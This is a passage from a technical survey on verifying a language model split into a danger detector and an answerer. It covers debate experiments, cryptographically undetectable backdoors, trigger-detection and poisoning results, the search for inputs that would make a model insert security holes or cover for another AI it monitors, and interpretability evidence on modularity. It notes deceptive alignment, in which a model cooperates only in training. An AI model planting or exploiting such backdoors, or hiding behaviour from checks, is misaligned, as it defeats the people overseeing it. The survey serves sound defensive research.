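Chen and colleagues remove Bob altogether, because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. Their verifier spot-checks a single prover, which works if the final output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of limited sensitivity. For example, a rule that tolerates errors in 10% of its answers has a ρ of at most about 10. However, Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the whole circuit to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can split her claims as the debate goes along.

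### Tests with language models

Some evidence suggests that ordinary debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that on code, logic and mathematics, a capable enough judge did better with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI. They tested debate as a way to reach verdicts, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems are meant for using debate to train the debaters. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* notes that few public experiments use debate for such training.

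In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator with the prover-estimator protocol. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion weights) on questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger language models replaced the human judge. After every batch of debates, they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and after every fifth batch they rewarded the prover for exposing errors and reaching correct answers.

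Neither model learned its role. The 1-billion-weight estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-weight model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because they trained the 8-billion-weight model for only 120 steps, and a prover that can't write a coherent argument can't be used to test whether dishonest arguments succeed. They also used shallow debates and didn't measure obfuscation. They say their results don't refute the protocol, and they recommend training the estimator first,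 on subclaims with reliable answers, and only then trying arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

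## The objection that danger can hide inside an opaque component

A sceptic can accept the whole top-level account of the detector-and-answerer model and still doubt that the model is safe, because the refusal rule is the same whether the detector D is sound or lets a chosen family of dangerous prompts through. D's owner can inspect every weight, but cryptographers have proved that for some networks this doesn't help to tell the two cases apart.

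### Backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell these changes to applicants. If a dishonest company trained the detector D, it could use such a key to slightly reword any dangerous prompt so that D would not flag it.

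They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Their two main theorems differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

The first theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The tester can query the classifier but can't read its weights, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original. (Someone who does read the weights still can't find such an input, but might notice the tampering.)

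In the second theorem, the tester gets the architecture, all the weights and the training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The theorem applies to a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while training fits the output layer. One version, for hidden units that compute cosines, assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, as much post-quantum cryptography does. The other, for ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0, assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually linked points hidden in a random graph. Later papers, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), extend undetectability to other restricted classes of network, in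 one case even against testers with unlimited computing power.

The second theorem places no limit on what a test may check, so it covers interpretability methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as they run in polynomial time. It also undermines certificates of robustness. Suppose a training procedure of this kind always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. A tampered classifier could be indistinguishable from these under every efficient test, even though every input could be changed slightly to fool it. No efficient test could therefore certify the robust classifiers and reject the tampered ones.

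The theorem does not show that today's language models contain such backdoors or that anyone could plant one. Training adjusts every layer of a language model, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. They also assume a dishonest trainer. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure exactly, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. Such a proof also doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

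*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a separate, worst-case result for ReLU networks in general. It considers triggers that are patches, which are fixed values written over one part of the input that force a particular classification whatever the rest of the input contains. Even checking a single patch is hard, because the patch has to work on every input. Deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP and that most complexity theorists believe is larger than NP.

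If someone replaced D with a tampered network, researchers could still confirm the refusal rule, record D's output on every prompt they try, and force D to return 0 or 1 to see whether the model responds as predicted. They would get the same results as with an untampered D. The account is still useful because any harmful answer has to get past D, so researchers know where to look. However, D is the one component they can't efficiently check.

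### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender doesn't necessarily need to know in advance whether a model has a backdoor. It might be enough to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about a class F of functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
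2. An input x* drawn at random from the distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from F that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to work out which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the function's full description.

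It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could see x* first, they would choose an f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function that returns 1 at a single random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

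If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence it can achieve depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If the VC dimension is d, that confidence is 1 minus some constant times dε, or one half, whichever is larger. The defender uses the function it has received to label a random sample, then predicts the value at the suspicious input from the sample alone. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs and loses about 0.15% of games.

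A rarer trigger is easier to defend against with this method, though harder to find by random testing. If the trigger is a single string of 100 bits and inputs are uniformly random, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the defender would almost always win even if d were in the trillions. But the method takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender limited to polynomial time can defend any efficiently learnable class of functions. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use labelled random examples to closely approximate any function in it. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip. This second result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.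 Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all networks, even if the defender is given the weights and the trigger.

Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth 20 receives one input in 2²⁰. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of ending at depth 20 or more.

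Suppose f and f* disagree on x*, which ends at depth a in f and depth b in f*. Every input that matches x* on the bits the two trees read gets the same two outputs, so f and f* differ on at least one input in 2^(a+b). If the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, then a + b is at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20. The defender can run the tree once and raise the alarm if the input ends at depth 20 or more.

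Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its output. It comes close to what interpretability researchers would like to do with networks, but it may not generalise easily. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor in which every gate often receives every possible pattern of inputs, so a defender can't detect the trigger by looking for an unusual pattern at a single gate. The defender might first have to rewrite the formula in a more revealing form.

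The wider motivation for this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because the situations in which a deceptive model misbehaves aren't chosen at random, and a defence that relearns the model's behaviour may also relearn the deception, since learning produced it. But the model's developers have records of the entire training process, which the defender in the game doesn't get.

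### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to defend against a suspect model without trying to detect anything wrong with it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The defender uses the suspect model to compute new answers. A proof shows that any other model that was accurate enough on average would have led to essentially the same answers, so the attacker's choice among such models makes no practical difference.

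The defender can easily check the model's average accuracy on labelled samples, but must assume that the true labels are close to a function of a suitable kind, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give methods for three kinds of function.

The first kind takes strings of bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. The method works if every weight is either zero or at least τ in magnitude. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits meet this condition. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights. An attacker who changes only a few outputs can't hide a large weight or create a false one. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled data.

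For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024-bit inputs, τ is 1/512, and the theorem for yes-or-no labels requires the suspect model to be wrong on fewer than one input in 38 million. Even so, the model is useful to the defender. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this type of function from random examples. If they are right, the defender couldn't efficiently train a replacement from such examples.

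The other two kinds are linear functions and polynomials of several real numbers. To find the value of a linear function at x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. As in self-correction, each query on its own is uniformly random, so the method works even if the attacker has corrupted every value near x*. By contrast, the noise-averaging defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed queries only points near x*, and protects only against triggers that change the input by less than a known amount.

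Extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the basic method can guarantee an answer within €2,000 only if the model is within €1 of the truth on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a better method reduces this loss of accuracy. For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the loss grows roughly as (nd²)^d.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that if the true labels have no structure, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples as learning the function from scratch. For D, the true label is whether a prompt is dangerous. Nobody has shown that this is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a sum of a few parities, and real prompts are nothing like uniformly random strings. Removing a backdoor might be easier in a small component deep inside a network, if the top-level account established that the component's job was a simple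 calculation. But its inputs would come from the rest of the network and probably wouldn't be uniform either.

### Backdoors that enter through poisoned data

An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has much less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies this kind of attack, which accounts for most published backdoors in language models. Let V be the rule that determines whether an input x is a trigger. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen response when V(x) = 1 and to behave normally otherwise.

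Kaneko's main lemma applies when training on m examples, labelled according to V, produces a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. The training procedure is then a method for learning V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of its own can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers, with the same expected error rates. For example, if the attacker's procedure produces models that miss 10% of triggers and respond to 5% of other inputs, so does the defender's. If half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's verdicts are then wrong 7.5% of the time.

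Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that only the attacker can learn. If V is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If it isn't, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can see any key the attacker includes in the input, and a key that isn't in the input can influence the model only through the labels.

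The lemma requires V to enter training only through the labels, and the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate. The defender must also know the training procedure, be able to tell when the backdoor has fired and, most importantly, have labelled examples of triggers. These are demanding assumptions. A defender with thousands of known triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, and the result then helps them block triggers that the attacker hasn't used yet. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide such examples, and that an attacker can make triggers hard to obtain.

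The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first, each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and half of all sequences were triggers. One secret rule asked whether the number in a particular position was at least 512. The other depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and gradient-based training is known to fail on rules of that type. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the same number of examples. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, their accuracy on new sequences was as follows, where 50% is chance:

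| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Weighted sum: attacker | Weighted sum: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models fitted the weighted-sum rule on 82% to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

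In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. To reach 95% accuracy, the defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up. The defender then had to find its own examples, using an existing tool that guesses likely triggers from the model's weights. This made no difference for one or two strings, but for three to eight the defender needed a sample about one size larger. With ten strings, most runs failed. So for simple triggers of this type, the weights were enough to get the examples that the lemma assumes. In a third experiment, on three published attacks with subtler triggers such as a writing style, the attacker's accuracy (79% to 90%) was also close to the defender's (80% to 88%).

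These results don't conflict with the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because a dishonest trainer can influence the model through more than the labels. They offer limited reassurance about a model that develops hidden bad behaviour without an attacker, because nobody then has a set of labelled triggers, and collecting one would mean catching the model misbehaving many times.

### Whether a small top level makes detection easier

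UK AISI asked whether backdoors are easier to detect in a model that is a small circuit calling heuristic functions. They aren't if only the top level has to be small. Any network N that might have an undetectable backdoor can be the single component of such a model, whose top-level circuit is then one oracle gate that calls N and returns its output. An efficient test for backdoors in every model with a one-gate top level would also detect them in N, which the theorem rules out. Requiring more components doesn't help, because N could be D in the refusal rule.

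The components therefore need their own limit, but a limit on depth alone may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that some of the cryptography behind their first theorem fits in a network only four layers deep. Excluding anything that looks like encryption wouldn't be enough either. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a random linear map that compresses its input, an ordinary building block of machine learning, already contains a problem as hard as those in lattice cryptography, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

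A sufficient limit would restrict the components to a class that stays efficiently defendable when a small circuit combines them. It isn't enough for each component to be simple, because AND and NOT gates are about as simple as components can be, and enough of them can form any circuit.

Decision trees show how the two limits work together. Suppose D and a one-bit version of A are both decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. Attaching a copy of A's tree to every leaf of D's gives a single tree for the whole model, with at most a million leaves. The depth test still works if inputs are uniformly random. The defender would raise the alarm at depth 30, which random inputs reach less than 0.1% of the time, and would catch nearly all backdoors that affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. But with ten components, the combined tree could have 10³⁰ leaves, and the defender would have to raise the alarm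 at a depth of about 110. The bound gets exponentially worse with the number of components, so it matters that the top level is small.

No one has shown that the parts of a trained network resemble small decision trees. A looser limit would allow polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length. This class would suit the problem well, because a top level of fixed depth over such components is still a circuit of logarithmic depth. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the class is efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption it isn't efficiently learnable, so a defence couldn't rely on relearning the function and would probably have to be mechanistic.

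If the top-level account is correct and D really is a separate component, the model's owner can also avoid the problem by discarding D and training a new detector on trusted data. Retraining from scratch is always possible, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat it as the baseline that a cleverer defence has to beat. Retraining a detector takes far less compute than retraining a whole language model. The new detector would still make mistakes, but the old trainer wouldn't have chosen them.

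### Eliciting bad contexts

UK AISI links the small-circuit question to eliciting bad contexts, the search for inputs on which a model would behave maliciously. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code in one context but would insert a security hole in another. If developers could find the second context before it occurs, they could include similar situations in training. In the same way, they might find inputs that would make one AI cover for another it is supposed to monitor, or a counterargument that both sides in a debate have learned to avoid.

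It is easy to check whether a given context is bad, but the model may not contain the information needed to find one. For the backdoors in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' first theorem, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor, even with a full description of the network. Under standard assumptions, then, no efficient method can find bad contexts for every model that has them.

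The researchers who proposed the task anticipated that constructing a bad context might be harder for a model than determining that one exists. They expect this difficulty to be a small part of the problem in practice. That seems reasonable for a model without a malicious designer. If such a model misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity, that opportunity must be able to arise without a secret key.

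Jailbreaks raise a different objection. With enough optimisation of the input, almost any language model may produce almost any output. A search for bad contexts would then always succeed, so its success would reveal nothing about how the model is disposed to behave. One proposed remedy is to count only contexts that lead to a sustained series of bad actions, but a strong jailbreak might cause that too, even in a model with no harmful aims of its own. Another is to ask whether the model would start behaving badly on inputs that nobody designed to cause it. This is closer to the intended question but still lacks a precise definition. The objection matters less to someone running the detector-and-answerer model as a public service, because they want to know about every prompt that produces a harmful answer, including jailbreaks.

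UK AISI asked about nontrivial small-circuit settings, since trivial ones are easy to construct. If D and A are decision trees with 1,000 leaves each, a computer can check all million pairs of leaves and list every pair in which D returns 0 and A gives a harmful answer. But both trees are fully readable, so neither is opaque. At the other extreme, D could always return 0 and A could be an arbitrary circuit that gives a harmful answer only when the prompt satisfies a long list of logical conditions. Finding a bad context would then be as hard as any problem in NP.

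The cases in between don't appear to have a published answer. The existing defences avoid searching for the trigger. Christiano and colleagues wait for it to arrive, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues never look for it. Kaneko's theorem assumes a supply of triggers.

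## Do trained networks divide into a top level and separable parts?

A suspect detector can be replaced only if it is a separate part of the model. In complexity theory, an oracle is separate by definition, but a trained network's detector may not be. Training adjusts all of the network's weights together to improve the final output, and nothing requires the network to detect dangerous prompts in one part and write answers in another.

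### What would count as a separate part

If D and A were separate parts of a trained network, researchers should be able to do the following:

- Remove D without damaging A, and the other way round. Without D, the model would answer dangerous prompts but write as well as before. Neuroscientists call the two-way result a double dissociation, and treat it as the best evidence that two abilities rely on different machinery.
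- Find the same D at work wherever the model has to judge danger, whether the prompt is a question, a story or a piece of code.
- Join D to a different answerer and get a model that refuses the same prompts.
- List everything D sends to the rest of the network. In the refusal rule, that is a single bit.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network divides into a top level and separable parts. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning on combinations of string operations could then perform the operations individually and in new combinations. A network with one reusable part per operation would behave this way, but so might a network without such parts.

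Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each token. Every head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back into it.

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" for a subset of a network's units responsible for some behaviour. Below, "task circuit" refers to a circuit in this sense, to distinguish it from the top-level circuit.

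### Steps that researchers have traced inside Claude

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a network because most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual reason given is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a substitute for the MLP blocks. The substitute has up to 30 million units, called features, of which only a few hundred are active on any token. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, with a node for each active feature and an arrow for each effect of one feature on another.

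In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The researchers then intervened in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence, on one prompt, that the features can be selectively removed and recombined. But the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin,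 so a top-level account containing only the two steps would be incomplete.

The results for addition are similar. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

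### What the graphs leave out

The substitute reproduces the MLP blocks only approximately. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the substitute for a small 18-layer model on its own. On prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence, it and the original chose the same next token only half the time.

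To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts as "error nodes", which make the output exact but have no explanation and no inputs. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features, and the rest began at error nodes. The researchers also prune the graphs because the full versions are too large to read. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by another 20%.

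The method also doesn't explain attention patterns. It takes them as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the answer came from a feature that is active just after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

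One failed trace bears directly on the detector. Somebody asked Claude for a password-stealing macro in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Features related to refusal were active, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They could see something like D's output but couldn't find its inputs. A successful jailbreak might be even harder to trace. The graphs include only active features by default, so if the jailbreak worked by suppressing the features that lead to refusal, those features would be missing unless somebody added them.

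Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so even a collection of good graphs doesn't establish the refusal rule, which is a claim about all prompts.

### Combining task circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked for reusable parts in a setting that should favour them. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing and repeating. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron outputs that could perform it with all the others held at their average values. These sets, called task circuits, contained between 13% and 39% of the outputs.

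The overlap between circuits suggests some reuse. Roughly half of the copying circuit, which is the smallest, also belongs to each of the circuits for the other single-string operations. With random sets of the same sizes, the overlap would be about 15% to 20%. The circuit for repeating a string can also copy one with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit can't repeat one.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every output that belonged to either one. They tested the merger of "repeat" and "reverse" on "echo", the task of writing out a string and doubling its last symbol. The two circuits scored 6% and 0% separately and 78% when merged. However, merging reduced accuracy on reversing from 96% to 10%.

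On closer inspection, this looks less like a program calling two subroutines. Repeating and reversing a string, in either order, doesn't produce an echo. The full network could already echo almost perfectly, and a merged circuit is a larger piece of that network, so the merger may have restored an ability rather than created one. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the merger shifts the network's internal activity towards a task it can already perform.

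Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, combined far more circuits. They extracted 39 task circuits, each detecting one English vowel or consonant, from HuBERT, a network trained on speech. Simple merging again did badly, because circuits that kept 15% to 20% of the weights dominated those that kept 2% to 3%, and a connection that one circuit needed could harm another. Wei and colleagues therefore merged the circuits one weight matrix at a time, and accepted a merger only if no circuit's score dropped by more than 0.02.

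They used the result to transcribe two-sound syllables. One more circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system then calls the consonant and vowel detectors in that order. It transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the 39 circuits ran separately. This system does have a small top level that calls opaque parts, but the researchers wrote that top level themselves, and the experiment doesn't show that HuBERT has one of its own. Transcribing two-sound syllables is also about as simple as a speech task can be.

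In 2020 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber searched several standard kinds of network for the weights behind particular functions, and found that the networks often did not reuse those weights when a task required the same function again. Later studies of language models, however, found plenty of sharing. In GPT-2 Medium, two related tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common. The researchers who measured this overlap took it as a sign that the two tasks used the same algorithm, but heads that every task needs would also produce it.

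### Consistent parts and specific parts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with single neurons.

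| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the coarse level, a model uses much the same units on every example of a task, but it also uses them for other tasks. Removing the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. At the fine level, removing a task's neurons mainly damages that task, but the neurons change from one example to the next. A second method of estimating importance gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Features did no better than neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

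Either result would be a problem for a detector. If D consists of whole blocks, removing or replacing it will probably harm abilities unrelated to danger. If D consists of neurons, the ones that matter for 1,000 known dangerous requests may differ from those that matter for the next request.

Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that were in addition's circuit but not in the other task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This fits the separate digit and size paths in Claude, and arithmetic may be unusually well suited to having its own part of the network.

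Sharing units between tasks does not by itself rule out the small-circuit picture, since a program can call the same subroutine for many purposes and still have parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 units, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani think these blocks may do general work that everything later depends on, such as supplying stored knowledge. But a part with that many functions is hard to describe with a contract as short as "returns 1 on dangerous prompts", and a small top level is of little use if nobody can state what its parts do.

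A more basic problem is that the answer depends on the method. For the same task, the two ways of estimating importance produced circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits, whereas circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) questions whether a function has a unique circuit at all. It reports two circuits for one language task, working out who received something in a sentence, that both achieve perfect accuracy but overlap by just 4.1%. So a small set of units that can do a job on its own need not be the set that the whole network relies on.

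### Separate directions where no neuron is separate

All of these studies choose their units in advance, but a network's real parts might each be spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs d + t and another outputs d − t, where d measures how dangerous a prompt is and t how technical it is. Silencing either neuron damages both measurements. But the two outputs add up to 2d, so a researcher can calculate d and subtract it from both neurons. This erases the information about danger and leaves t and −t.

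Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for separations like this one. They look first for two groups of neurons, then for a rotation that separates two functions, and finally for a more general linear map. Each step allows everything the previous one did and more. The directions that carry one function form a subspace.

Their clearest results come from small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from psychology experiments, including responding in the opposite direction to a signal and picking the stronger of two signals. Saha and colleagues erased one function at a time and computed a score that rose with damage to that function and fell with damage to others. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Someone who studied only the neurons would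 have concluded that the two tasks could not be separated.

The evidence on language models is weaker. In models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights, Saha and colleagues separated a grammar subspace from a meaning subspace, then checked which sentences lay close together in each. For one model, nearby sentences matched in grammar 94% less often in the meaning subspace than in the grammar subspace. When they could only sort neurons into two groups, the difference was 33%. They didn't test whether erasing either subspace would make the model lose one ability and keep the other, but they suggest a test of this kind as a next step.

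These results partly support the small-circuit picture. A subspace holds one of the network's results, so it corresponds to a wire in the top-level circuit. Such a wire could carry D's verdict even if no neuron is devoted to the verdict, but the results don't show that a separate part computes it. The search also needs examples of the two functions, so somebody has to name the functions first. The directions left over after the separation can still hold information that the tasks use.

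### One channel for every part

In the refusal rule, D can affect the output only through one bit. In a transformer, D writes to the residual stream, where every later head and block can read what it wrote. A stream of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits per token. The architecture doesn't confine D to one of those bits or stop A from reading signals that aren't in the top-level account. A transformer has no equivalent of the isolated chambers that hold untrusted programs in a private data system.

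Ameisen and colleagues encountered a version of this when they tried to map connections that hold for all prompts. Because millions of features share the stream, almost any two are connected, and some connections are strong even though the two features are never active together on ordinary text. For a feature that prepares the model to name a game, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers call this interference and filter it out by giving more weight to features that tend to be active together.

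The filter is reasonable for explaining what the model normally does. But it removes the connections one would worry about in a safety claim, because an attacker could write a prompt that activates two features that ordinary text never activates together. Such prompts may or may not be easy to find. The intervention experiments might not reveal these connections either. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they suppress a feature, so their results exclude any effect the feature has by redirecting attention.

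### Training a network to come apart

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the stream.

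The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two ways of continuing a program. The task circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The model still performed a task when the researchers froze everything outside its circuit, but did badly when they froze only the circuit.

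The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow them all. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Several layers later, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. That is close to a narrow interface, and the other 32 are few enough to check one by one. But the interface widens quickly with harder tasks. A circuit that tracks whether a list is nested inside another has six main channels with 283 connections.

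Understanding the nested-list circuit let the researchers predict failures. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal until the model no longer detects that it is inside a nested list. Long lists did cause this failure, both in the model they studied and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. At a fixed size, sparser models are easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Increasing the size improves both interpretability and prediction, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

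Sparse models also remain mostly unexplained at the level of single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. A rule counted if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and this held up on new text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had an explanation, and 9.6% in a second sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. (Other researchers try to split an ordinary model's weights into simpler pieces after training, an approach called parameter decomposition.)

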